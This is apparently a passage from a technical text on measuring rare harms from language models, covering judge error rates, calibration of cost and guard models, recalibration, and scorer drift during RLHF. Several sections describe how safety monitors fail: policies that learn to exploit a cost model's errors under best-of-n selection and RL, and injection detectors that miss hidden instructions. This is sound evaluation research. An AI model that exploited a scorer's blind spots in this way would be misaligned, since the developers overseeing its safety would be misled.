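Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the queries.

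The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A tester can't rely on a single forecast to tell whether the worst query produces a harmful output once in 100 tries or once in 10,000.

These tests mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from a model's token probabilities. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But the harmful behaviour was less rare in this test, and even assuming that the worst deployment query would match the worst evaluation query gave an error of only 0.47 orders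 of magnitude, or a factor of three.

A deployment can also cause harm even if no single query is especially likely to produce it. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is over 99%. Forecasts of this total risk from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

All these forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This may hold for ordinary users, but attackers change their queries once they learn what works. The forecasts also depend on the shape of the tail, which testers have to infer from ten queries.

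Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for similar forecasts and report a close match on unseen queries. However, they randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests to evaluation and 70% to deployment. Almost every request had rewrites in both sets, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

### When judge errors outnumber real harms

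People can't label millions of responses, so large tests rely on an automated judge. Pinterest does something similar to measure how common rule-breaking content is on its platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes Pinterest's system, in which a risk model helps select content and a language model labels it.

Even a very accurate judge can be useless for measuring a rare harm, because its mistakes distort the measured rate just as annotators' mistakes do. With a true harm rate of θ, a sensitivity of s (the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags) and a false-alarm rate of f, the share of all outputs that it flags is

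$$m = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful output but also 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, then the measured rate m is about 11 in 10,000. That is about eleven times the true rate, and about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms, even though the judge labels 99.9% of outputs correctly.

A judge can also understate the rate of harm when harm is more common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false alarms and missed harms cancel out when the true rate is f/(f + 1 − s), where f is the judge's false-alarm rate and s is the share of harmful outputs it catches. For a judge that misses 10% of harmful outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that rate is about 1%. The judge overstates harm when the true rate is lower than this and understates it when the true rate is higher.

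If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.0011 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. The corrected rate doubles if testers estimate the false-alarm rate at 0.0009 instead of 0.001, and becomes negative if they estimate it at 0.0012.

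Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{n_1}\right]$$

where n is the number of outputs that the judge screens, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs with human labels. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny, so the precision of the false-alarm rate matters most. In the example, bringing the standard error down to half the true rate would take about 400,000 labelled harmless outputs, even if the judge screened an unlimited number. People could reach the same precision by labelling 40,000 random outputs directly. Correcting for false alarms therefore costs ten times as many labels as doing without the judge.

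Having people review the judge's flags takes much less labeling. In a million outputs, this judge would flag about 1,100, of which about 100 would be real harms. Reviewing all the flags removes the false alarms, and the remaining labels can go to a random sample of the outputs the judge passed.

The correction is also unstable when s − f is small, because it divides by this difference, a common measure of a test's quality called Youden's J. At a J of 0.1, errors in the numerator become ten times as large. Even a high J is not enough for rare harms, as the example shows with a judge whose J is 0.999.

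Researchers disagree about whether testers can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on new data if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an output is truly positive or negative. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that this condition often fails when testers move from one model to another. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and only 0.09 on another's. Where the mismatch was severe, sharing error rates between two models made the worse one appear better, with high apparent confidence. In simulations, the corrected comparison could be further from the truth than the raw one.

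Those were exam questions, but safety judges have the same weakness. Eiras and colleagues found that some judges missed a much larger share of harmful responses when the responses were rewritten as stories. Testers should therefore measure a judge's error rates on outputs from the policy they are testing.

When a judge flags no outputs, the correction has no flags to adjust. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case from tests of AI agents that handle transactions, where the judge caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate, but testers who know the judge's sensitivity can still calculate an upper bound. If a judge with sensitivity s flags none of n outputs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/(sn). With a sensitivity of 20% and 30,000 outputs, that bound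 is 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if reliable human labelers had found no harm in the same outputs. The judge's bound assumes that it catches unknown harms as often as the known ones used to measure its sensitivity.

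## Measuring calibration near the threshold and in the upper tail

Once testers have a labelled sample and know how many outputs each label represents, they can compare the harm rates implied by the cost scores with the rates estimated from human labels. Averaging over all outputs can hide miscalibration in the binding region.

A cost model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still badly underestimate the risk of a small group of outputs. Suppose it scores 10,000 outputs. It gives 9,900 of them a 1% chance of harm, and 99 of those, exactly 1%, are harmful. It gives the other 100 a 5% chance, but 55 of them are harmful. The ECE is only 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 percentage points, even though those 100 outputs include 55 of the 154 harmful ones (36%). A 5% chance corresponds to a cost score of −2.9, so a cut-off of zero would pass all 100.

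### From scores to bands

Testers first turn each cost score C into a probability, σ(C). They should also keep the raw scores, because the sigmoid maps both −6 and −12 to nearly 0.

The next step is to group the outputs. ECE usually comes from ten bins of equal width, so the lowest bin runs from 0% to 10% and takes in every cost score below −2.2. After safety training, that could be nearly everything the policy writes. Bins with equal numbers of outputs are better, but a tenth of the sample is still a wide group when the problem lies in the top hundredth. For the 10,000 outputs above, the highest occupied bin looks like this:

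| Way of grouping | Outputs in highest bin | Predicted harm | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bins of equal width | 10,000 | 1.04% | 1.54% |
| Ten bins of equal size | 1,000 | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Bands by score, with the top 1% separate | 100 | 5% | 55% |

ECE is 0.5 points in all three cases, so it doesn't help in choosing a grouping. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found almost no difference between equal-width and equal-size bins for language models used as content moderators. But half the items in that benchmark were harmful, so the result is weak evidence about samples where nearly every output has a low score.

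Testers can divide the raw scores into bands at −6, −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and also report the top 1% separately. They should fix the cuts before they see any labels, since they could otherwise choose cuts that hide a calibration gap. If they sampled some bands more heavily than others, they have to weight the results when they combine bands.

Grouping by score only works if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

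Testers then plot the observed harm rate in each band with a confidence interval. A logarithmic scale is easier to read because ordinary axes squeeze 1% and 5% into one corner. In the top band of the example, 55 harmful outputs out of 100 give a 95% interval of about 45% to 65%, which rules out the predicted 5%. Detecting smaller errors near the threshold takes more labels. Where about half the outputs are harmful, 100 labels give a margin of 10 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes about 400 labels.

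Exact binomial intervals are safer than the bootstrap in the lowest bands. The bootstrap redraws the labelled outputs many times to see how much the result varies. If all 300 labels in a band are "harmless", every redraw will be all harmless too, so the interval has no width even though the true rate of harmful outputs could be 1%.

Small samples also inflate ECE, because it counts every gap as positive. A perfectly calibrated band at 50% with 100 labels shows an average gap of four points by chance. The report should therefore show the band from −1 to +1 and the top 1% separately, with the number of labels in each. It should also list the scores of any severe harms that testers found by other means, because a severe harm scored at −6 falls in neither group.

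### Measures for the binding region

The simplest alternative to ECE is the signed error in each band, which is the observed harm rate minus the predicted rate. A positive error means the model underestimates harm, as in the top band of the example, where the error is +50 percentage points.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) connects this error to the harm that a cut-off lets through. Whatever the cut-off, the outputs that pass it satisfy

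$$\text{harm rate} = \text{average predicted chance of harm} + \text{average signed error}$$

In the example, every output scores below a cut-off of 50% and so passes. The average prediction is 1.04%, the average signed error is 0.50 points, and the harm rate is their sum, 1.54%. ECE cannot replace the average signed error in this sum because it discards the direction of the error.

However, signed errors can cancel. If the cost model had given the 9,900 outputs a 1.5% chance of harm instead of 1%, its overestimate there would almost exactly offset its underestimate in the top band. The average would look right, so testers need the signed error for each band as well as the total.

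Missed harm at the working threshold is the share of harmful outputs that score below that threshold. It is 100% in the example, but it would also be 100% if only five of the top 100 outputs were harmful, as predicted. A high miss rate therefore shows that the threshold misses a large share of harmful outputs, but it doesn't prove that the model is poorly calibrated.

Researchers have also proposed measures that give more weight to confident mistakes. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, divide each error by the chance of error that the model's confidence implied, then average over all predictions:

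$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{conf}_i}$$

Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) should be about 1 for a calibrated model, and a value of 10 means the errors would be normal in a dataset ten times as large. They prove that ECE can stay below 1/N while CSR grows without limit. For instance, in a set of 10,000 outputs, one harmful output scored at −14 adds about 120 to CSR but at most 0.01 percentage points to ECE. A harmless output mislabeled as harmful would have the same effect, so testers should recheck the labels behind any extreme CSR value.

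In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) calculates calibration error on harmful inputs alone, using detectors of prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in text that a language model reads. One detector had an ordinary ECE of 0.062 on documents carrying scams and misinformation, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas proves that m confident misses among N inputs can add no more than m/N to ordinary ECE, so their contribution shrinks as attacks become rarer. Even the 0.062 was not a good result, because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, and a detector that scored every input as zero would have had an ECE of 0.072.

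The table applies these measures to the 10,000 outputs, and to a calibrated version in which five of the top 100 are harmful.

| Measure | Miscalibrated model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.5 points | 0 |
| Signed error, top 1% | +50 points | 0 |
| CSR, all outputs | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| CSR, top 1% | 11 | 1 |
| Error on harmful outputs alone | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| Missed harm at a score of zero | 100% | 100% |

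Over the whole sample, CSR exceeds 1 by about one standard deviation, which could easily be chance, but on the top 1% the excess is clear. Measuring the top 1% separately matters more here than the choice of formula.

Measuring error only on harmful outputs ranks the worse-calibrated of the two models above the better-calibrated one. It compares every prediction with 100%, so it penalises a model for predicting 1% even when exactly 1% of such outputs are harmful. This bias comes from selecting outputs by label. The measure shows how low the predicted probabilities were for the harmful outputs, but it doesn't test calibration.

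Biswas also reports severity, the detector's average confidence that the attacks it missed were safe. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to estimate it, although the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Much of this follows from the cut-offs, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. Missed attacks had to score below the cut-off, so severity could not fall below 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this floor and adds that missed attacks scored only 0.001 to 0.007 on average. For a cost model with a cut-off at a 50% chance of harm, the floor would be 0.5 and severity would be more informative.

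None of this accounts for how much damage an output could do, so testers can also multiply each band's signed error by the average severity weight of its harmful outputs. If harm in the top band is 20 times as damaging as harm elsewhere, the band's contribution rises from 0.5 to 10, and it holds 92% of the weighted harm instead of 36%. Somebody has to choose the weights, and one output with a very large weight can dominate the result, so testers should report the unweighted figures as well.

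Hu uses a similar weight to compare whole models. If r is the share of content that is harmful and a missed harm costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the cost of a model's errors is

$$(1-r)\times\text{false-alarm rate} + r\,\lambda\times\text{miss rate}$$

OLMo-2-7B had a false-alarm rate of 10% and missed 54% of harmful items, while Gemma-2-9B had a false-alarm rate of 27% and missed 7.5%. If 1% of content is harmful, OLMo has the lower weighted error until a miss counts as much as about 37 false alarms. Someone worried about weapons instructions would set λ far higher. OLMo also had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, so choosing by ECE would have favoured the model that missed the largest share of harmful items.

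### What tests of guard models have found

Liu and colleagues provided the early baseline for guard models in 2024, when they tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks. On responses from the Safe RLHF test set, ECE ranged from 9.4% for MD-Judge to 30.9% for a version of Aegis-Guard. On adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Several of the models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the responses. In a set of jailbreak responses, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on those from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala.

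Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared thirteen guard models, most of them newer, on seven datasets. Average ECE ranged from 8.75% to 25.77%. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two.

WildGuard's ECE on Safe RLHF data was 23.3% in the earlier study and 6.0% in the later one, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 25.3% to 7.4%. Lek and colleagues used only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, which may explain much of the difference, so we can't conclude from it that guard models have become better calibrated. ECE depends on the dataset as well as the scorer, and a small change in how examples are selected can affect it more than a new generation of models.

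Lek and colleagues' other measures show errors that ECE misses. Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable average ECE of 12.7%, but its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 1.69, while the next worst was 0.64. They also count predictions that are wrong with more than 90% confidence. For a cost model, those would be harmful outputs scored below −2.2 and harmless ones scored above +2.2, and testers should count the two groups separately.

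Both studies calculate ECE from the model's confidence in the class it favours. With matching bins, calculating ECE by comparing predicted with observed harm always gives an equal or higher value. Neither study tested a cost model or analysed the binding region separately.

Another approach is to train a scorer to predict risk as a probability from the start. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the language model's word probabilities over an answer's opening tokens to estimate the chance that the answer will turn out unsafe. They completed each training opening 16 times, had a judge model mark each completion, and used the share marked unsafe as the training target. An opening could therefore have a risk of 25% instead of a forced yes or no. On openings from the model Qwen3-8B in one dataset, ProbGuard's ECE was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best existing monitor. Across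 nine combinations of model and dataset, its average ECE was 71.9% lower than the best alternative's, and its average Brier score was 79.6% lower.

The comparison favours ProbGuard because the same kind of judge-based estimate was used for both training and testing. In a separate check against human annotations, the judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses. At that rate, an opening that never leads to harm would have an average target of 5.8%, so a model that matched the target perfectly would overstate the risk. The result therefore shows calibration to a judge rather than to harm. The method could carry over to cost models, with the share of human votes as the target.

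### What recalibration can repair

If a test finds a mismatch, developers may be able to correct the scores without retraining the cost model. They fit a correction on one set of labelled outputs and check it on another, because a flexible correction can match almost any set it was fitted to.

*Temperature scaling* divides every score by one positive number T, which gives a probability of σ(C/T). Developers choose the T with the lowest log loss on the labelled set. A T above 1 pulls all predictions towards 50%, which corrects general overconfidence. Dividing by T leaves a score of zero at zero and never changes a score's sign. In the running example, the top band has a score of −2.9 but a harm rate of 55%. No temperature can match that rate, because a negative score always gives a probability below 50%.

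Hu fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to six general-purpose language models, which cut their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This changed none of the models' decisions, so Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest temperature, still flagged 85% of harmless items.

Those gains came from fitting and testing on the same mixture of data. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard model's temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the other benchmarks. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine models, usually by no more than three percentage points. It rose for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them. A cost model's temperature should therefore be fitted on labelled outputs from the policy it will score. The same problem arises with reward models when the policy changes.

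*Scaling with an intercept*, also called Platt scaling, uses σ(aC + b). The slope a rescales the score, as a temperature does, and b moves the zero point to −b/a. With a at 2.9 and b at 8.8, this fits both groups in the example and puts the new zero at about −3. The fit is perfect only because there are two parameters and two groups. It also implies a 99.98% chance of harm at an old score of 0, where the example has no data.

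Setting the intercept without labels is risky. Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues tried, gives the guard model a blank input and treats any leaning in its answer as bias. MD-Judge gave a blank conversation an 89.3% chance of being safe, so the correction adds about 2.1 to every score. With the correction, MD-Judge's ECE on the Safe RLHF set rose from 9.4% to 35.9%. A related method, batch calibration, subtracts the model's average leaning across a batch of unlabelled outputs. If the average predicted chance of harm in a batch is 1%, an output with a 1% prediction ends up at 50%, so the method is unsuitable where harm really is rare.

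*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, instead of assuming a straight line. If four equally large score bands have harm rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 30%, it gives the middle two a shared rate of 5%. It can correct a model that is accurate at low scores but badly wrong at high ones, if there are enough labels at each end. When there are few labels, the steps in the upper tail reflect random variation in the sample.

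If none of the labelled outputs in the lowest step is harmful, isotonic regression gives every output in that step a 0% chance of harm. This converts back to a cost score of minus infinity, so a single such output would bring the average below any limit. Developers need to set a minimum probability no lower than the number of labels can justify. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested recalibration on fifteen datasets and found that standard methods, including isotonic regression and Platt scaling, can leave dangerously overconfident predictions.

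*Base-rate correction* deals with a change in how common harm is. As Lek and colleagues note for their own score, the sigmoid gives the right probability only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If r_old is the share of harmful outputs in the data behind the scores and r_new is the share now, the corrected score is

$$C' = C + \ln\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{1-r_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{1-r_{\text{old}}}$$

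Reducing the share of harmful outputs from 55%, as in *BeaverTails*, to 1% lowers every score by 4.8. An output that scored 0 before the change then has a 0.8% chance of being harmful instead of 50%, and one that scored +2 has about a 6% chance instead of 88%.

This correction is valid only if the share of harmful outputs has fallen while the kinds of harmful and harmless outputs have stayed the same. Safety training probably breaks that condition, because it removes the harms that the cost model detects and leaves those it misses. The correction would move a missed harm from −3 to −7.8 and lower its implied risk from 5% to 0.04%. Developers should apply it only if the corrected predictions match the observed rates in every band.

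| Method | New score | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | C/T | Scores that are too extreme or too cautious throughout | A misplaced zero point |
| Scaling with an intercept | aC + b | The same, and a constant shift | An error that bends or varies by prompt |
| Isotonic regression | Steps that never go down | Any distortion that preserves the order of the scores | A wrong order, or a tail with few labels |
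| Base-rate correction | C plus a constant | A change in how common harm is | A change in the kind of harm |

All four methods change the meaning of a limit on the average cost score. With a temperature of 3, a policy that averaged −3 now averages −1, so developers must set the limit again.

### Outputs with the same score

A correction that uses only the score must treat outputs with equal scores alike, so it can correct the cost model's probabilities but can't separate harmful outputs from harmless ones with the same score. After a perfect recalibration, all 100 outputs in the example's top band are assigned a 55% chance of harm. A cut-off at 50% then flags the 45 harmless outputs along with the 55 harmful ones, and a cut-off above 55% passes all 100.

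Two detectors in the study by Biswas illustrate the difference. Biswas tested both on hidden instructions that changed a model's behaviour without any harmful wording. A general language model used as a detector missed 80.5% of these attacks, but it ranked an attack above a harmless document 91% of the time and raised false alarms on only 0.1% of documents, so a lower cut-off could have caught more. ProtectAI-v2 ranked an attack above a harmless document just 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. With a new cut-off that limited false alarms on the harmless documents to 1%, it missed 99.3% of the attacks.

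Moving the cut-off can't correct wrongly ordered scores either. In examples from Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF cost model gave a harm score of 0.80 to a reply telling a novelist to call a locksmith, and 0.70 to a refusal to help someone get sensitive information from government databases. Both replies were labelled safe. A cut-off above 0.80 would pass them, but it would also pass every harmful response that scored below 0.80.

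Some of these errors come from the prompt. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each one first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging responses. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness with blank responses, to which Llama Guard 3 assigned a 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. Fitting a separate intercept for each type of prompt could remove part of such a shift, but developers would need a labelled sample for every type.

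## Retesting after the policy changes

A calibration test applies to the policy whose outputs people labelled. Further training, guided partly by the cost model, changes that policy, so the cost model's errors can become more common even though the cost model stays the same.

### Drift and selection

Part of the problem is passive drift. A cost model learns from responses that an earlier policy wrote. As the policy trains further, it may write longer answers or pick up new phrases, and the cost model then has to score text unlike its training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that for reward models, even unlimited labels on the old policy's responses do not solve this. A reward model that cannot match human judgement everywhere learns the best fit for those responses, which is generally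 not the best fit for the new policy's responses.

Drift alone could produce errors in either direction. Training adds a bias, because it favours responses with low cost scores whether they are harmless or the cost model has misjudged them. Suppose that 99% of a policy's responses are harmless and score −6. The other 1% open with a polite refusal and then give harmful instructions, and the cost model mistakenly scores them at −8. A developer draws several candidates for each prompt and keeps the one with the lowest score:

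| Candidates per prompt | Average score of those kept | Predicted harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.02 | 0.25% | 1% |
| 10 | −6.19 | 0.23% | 9.6% |
| 100 | −7.27 | 0.11% | 63% |
| 1,000 | −8.00 | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

The candidates come from the same policy throughout, so the policy doesn't drift during selection. The harm rate at each score doesn't change, since every response scored at −8 was harmful from the start. Before selection, the ECE was only about 1.2 percentage points because the mistake affected one response in a hundred.

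Random errors have a similar effect. If 100 responses are equally harmful and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest score is 2.5 points too low on average.

Reinforcement learning can change a policy much more than keeping the lowest-scored of 100 candidates does. Researchers measure the change by the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the starting one to produce the new policy's responses. Keeping the lowest-scored of 100 candidates moves a policy by at most 3.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small policies past 200 nats. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two methods change a policy in different ways, but the gap is very large.

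Testers can look for selection errors before training starts. For each of 200 prompts, they draw 100 candidates from the starting policy, then label the lowest-scored candidate and one chosen at random, for a total of 400 labels. If the lowest-scored responses are harmful more often than their scores imply, training will probably make those errors more common.

Separating the effect of drift from the effect of selection during training requires a control policy, trained for the same length of time against a second cost model fitted to different labels. The control's outputs also drift, but training has not selected them to exploit the first cost model's errors. If the first cost model misses more harm in its own policy's outputs than in the control's, selection is the likely reason. The comparison probably understates the effect of selection, because two cost models built in the same way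 miss some of the same kinds of harm.

### Accuracy across Safe RLHF's rounds

In each of Safe RLHF's three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected responses from the model they were then training and fitted a new cost model to them. They report these accuracies on test data:

| Cost model | Matches safety label | Ranks the more harmful response higher |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95.62% | 74.47% |
| Round 2 | 84.54% | 76.07% |
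| Round 3 | 85.88% | 74.17% |
| Unified | 85.83% | 70.44% |

Accuracy on safety labels fell by 11 points between the first and second rounds, while ranking accuracy hardly changed. Each round's model was tested on data from its own round, so the drop shows that second-round responses were harder to classify even for a model trained on that round's data. It is not evidence of a cost model going out of date.

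There are several possible reasons. By the second round, the policy could handle most of the original safety prompts, so researchers added prompts from red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful output), chosen because they exposed weaknesses the original prompts had missed. The policy's responses had changed as well. The first-round figure may also be too high if closely related responses appeared in both the training and test data.

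The unified model was trained and tested on data drawn equally from each round. Its accuracy is 2.9 points below the average of the three separate models on safety labels and 4.5 points below on rankings. The rounds may differ enough that one model cannot fit them all as well as three can, but a difference in the amount of training data could also explain the gap.

To find out how much accuracy a cost model loses when the policy changes, testers need to run every round's cost model on every round's data:

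| | Round 1 data | Round 2 data | Round 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 cost model | 95.62% | ? | ? |
| Round 2 cost model | ? | 84.54% | ? |
| Round 3 cost model | ? | ? | 85.88% |

Dai and colleagues published only the diagonal, which gives each cost model's accuracy on data from its own round. The most useful missing figure is the first-round model's accuracy on second-round data, because the policy that wrote those responses had trained against that model. If that accuracy were 84%, nearly all of the first-round model's fall from 95.6% would come from harder data, since the second-round model does hardly any better on the same data. If it were 70%, about 11 points of the fall would come from harder data and another 15 from the first-round model being out of date. The cells below the diagonal would show whether newer cost models have become worse at judging older kinds of response.

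This table still mixes new prompts with new responses. Testers can separate the two by having each round's policy answer both the original prompts and the red-team prompts. The same annotators should label all the responses in random order, since a change in how strictly people label could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the cost model's accuracy. Each cell should also report missed harm, false alarms and the signed error in each score band.

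Dai and colleagues released the data from all three rounds, so other researchers could fill in much of the table.

### Unfamiliar responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of drift without selection. They tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, then again after translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

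| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt performance much more than unfamiliar prompts, which lowered accuracy by two points and improved calibration. If cost models behave the same way, testers need responses from the current policy, not just new prompts paired with old responses.

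LeVine and colleagues also garbled the text by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing a growing share of the words. When they garbled the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they garbled the responses heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on ordinary text. This improvement is not very reassuring, because a useless model can still be well calibrated. The KL penalty in training discourages a policy from moving far from its starting point, so many of its new responses may be only mildly unfamiliar, the kind on which the model was most overconfident.

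These results come from one small model and one summarisation dataset. Translation can damage a summary and change which of two is better, in which case the model's correct choice would be counted as a mistake. The ECE here measures confidence in a choice between two responses, so it doesn't test a cost model's zero point. The researchers also didn't select the translations by score, so a policy trained against the scorer could cause larger errors.

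### Logging scores against the truth

Tasks with an answer key allow much closer monitoring. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. The reward was a 27-billion-parameter judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. They calibrated the judge once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and left it fixed. During each 100-step run, they compared the reward with the answer key on all 25,600 of the policy's answers, but did not use the key in training.

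The judge's calibration held up well over the run, with an ECE of 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a judge that used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities from next-word predictions. The average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the reward should have risen relative to true accuracy.

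A second experiment used only problems that the policy mostly failed. The average reward on these problems was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The judge still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time, so a ranking test would not have revealed the overconfidence.

A change in the base rate of correct answers could explain why the judge's estimates were too low in the main run and too high on the hard problems. Of the answers used to calibrate the judge, 36% were correct. The policy got over 70% of held-out problems right in the main run, but under 36% of the hard problems.

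The same effect would make a cost model overstate harm as safety training makes harm rarer. Selection makes the model understate harm, so the two errors can cancel and leave the average looking right. This is another reason to check the signed error in each score band.

Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers. They had not yet tried this on the hard maths problems, but on programming tasks 100 new labels cut the judge's ECE from 14.2% to 9.0%.

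Their monitoring method applies to harm better than their results do. A program can check every maths answer, but people have to judge harm and often disagree about it. The judge was also more than 15 times as large as the policy, while Safe RLHF's cost model and policy both had 7 billion parameters. A scorer may be easier to exploit when it is the same size as the policy. The study covers only one subject, with one random seed and short runs.

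Developers can still use answer keys to check a monitoring plan. They can train a policy on maths problems against a deliberately weak scorer, use only as many labels as they could collect for harm, and see whether the plan detects the exploitation that the full answer key reveals.

### Retraining the scorer

When a scorer becomes inaccurate, developers can retrain it on newly labelled outputs from the current policy. Wolf and colleagues did this with reward models over four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample. With the first-round scorer, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats. This no longer happened by the fourth round, although the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

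A better scorer often could not correct a policy that had already exploited an earlier scorer. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was more reliable. These findings come from simulated labels and a 410-million-parameter policy, so they are more useful for choosing a method than for estimating the size of the effect.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of scores with the larger model's, because averages can hide errors in the tail. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had changed enough, so a retrained scorer needs retesting too. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had also repeatedly adapted a reward model to a changing policy, and concluded that the reward might not be entirely reliable in later rounds.

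Their comparison starts by standardising the scores, so that two reward models count as equal if they would rank policies in the same order. Testers should omit this step for a cost model because it would hide errors in the zero point and the scale, and the constraint depends on both.

Some methods update the scorer with little or no new labelling. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model at every training step, using groups of the policy's own responses. This may help the model distinguish between new responses, but no human has judged them. If a cost model scores a new kind of harm as safe, training on more unlabelled examples of it will not correct the mistake. Each update also creates a new scorer, so earlier calibration results no longer apply.

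*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains a reward model on old labels while using unlabelled text from the new setting to make the model's internal representations of old and new text similar. With ten labelled examples from a safety dataset, this raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, while a model trained on the full set of labels reached 100%. When the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. The paper's theoretical limit on the error grows with the distance between old and new text, so the guarantee weakens as a policy's outputs become less like the old text.

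The method has a further risk for a cost model. About 55% of the labels in *BeaverTails* are "unsafe". If only 2% of a new policy's outputs are harmful, making them look like the *BeaverTails* responses could push many harmless outputs towards the harmful responses in that dataset. Wu and Choudhury tested how well scores ordered responses, but not whether the scores stayed calibrated.

### Why reweighting old labels fails

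Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give each one an importance weight, so that responses typical of the new policy count for more:

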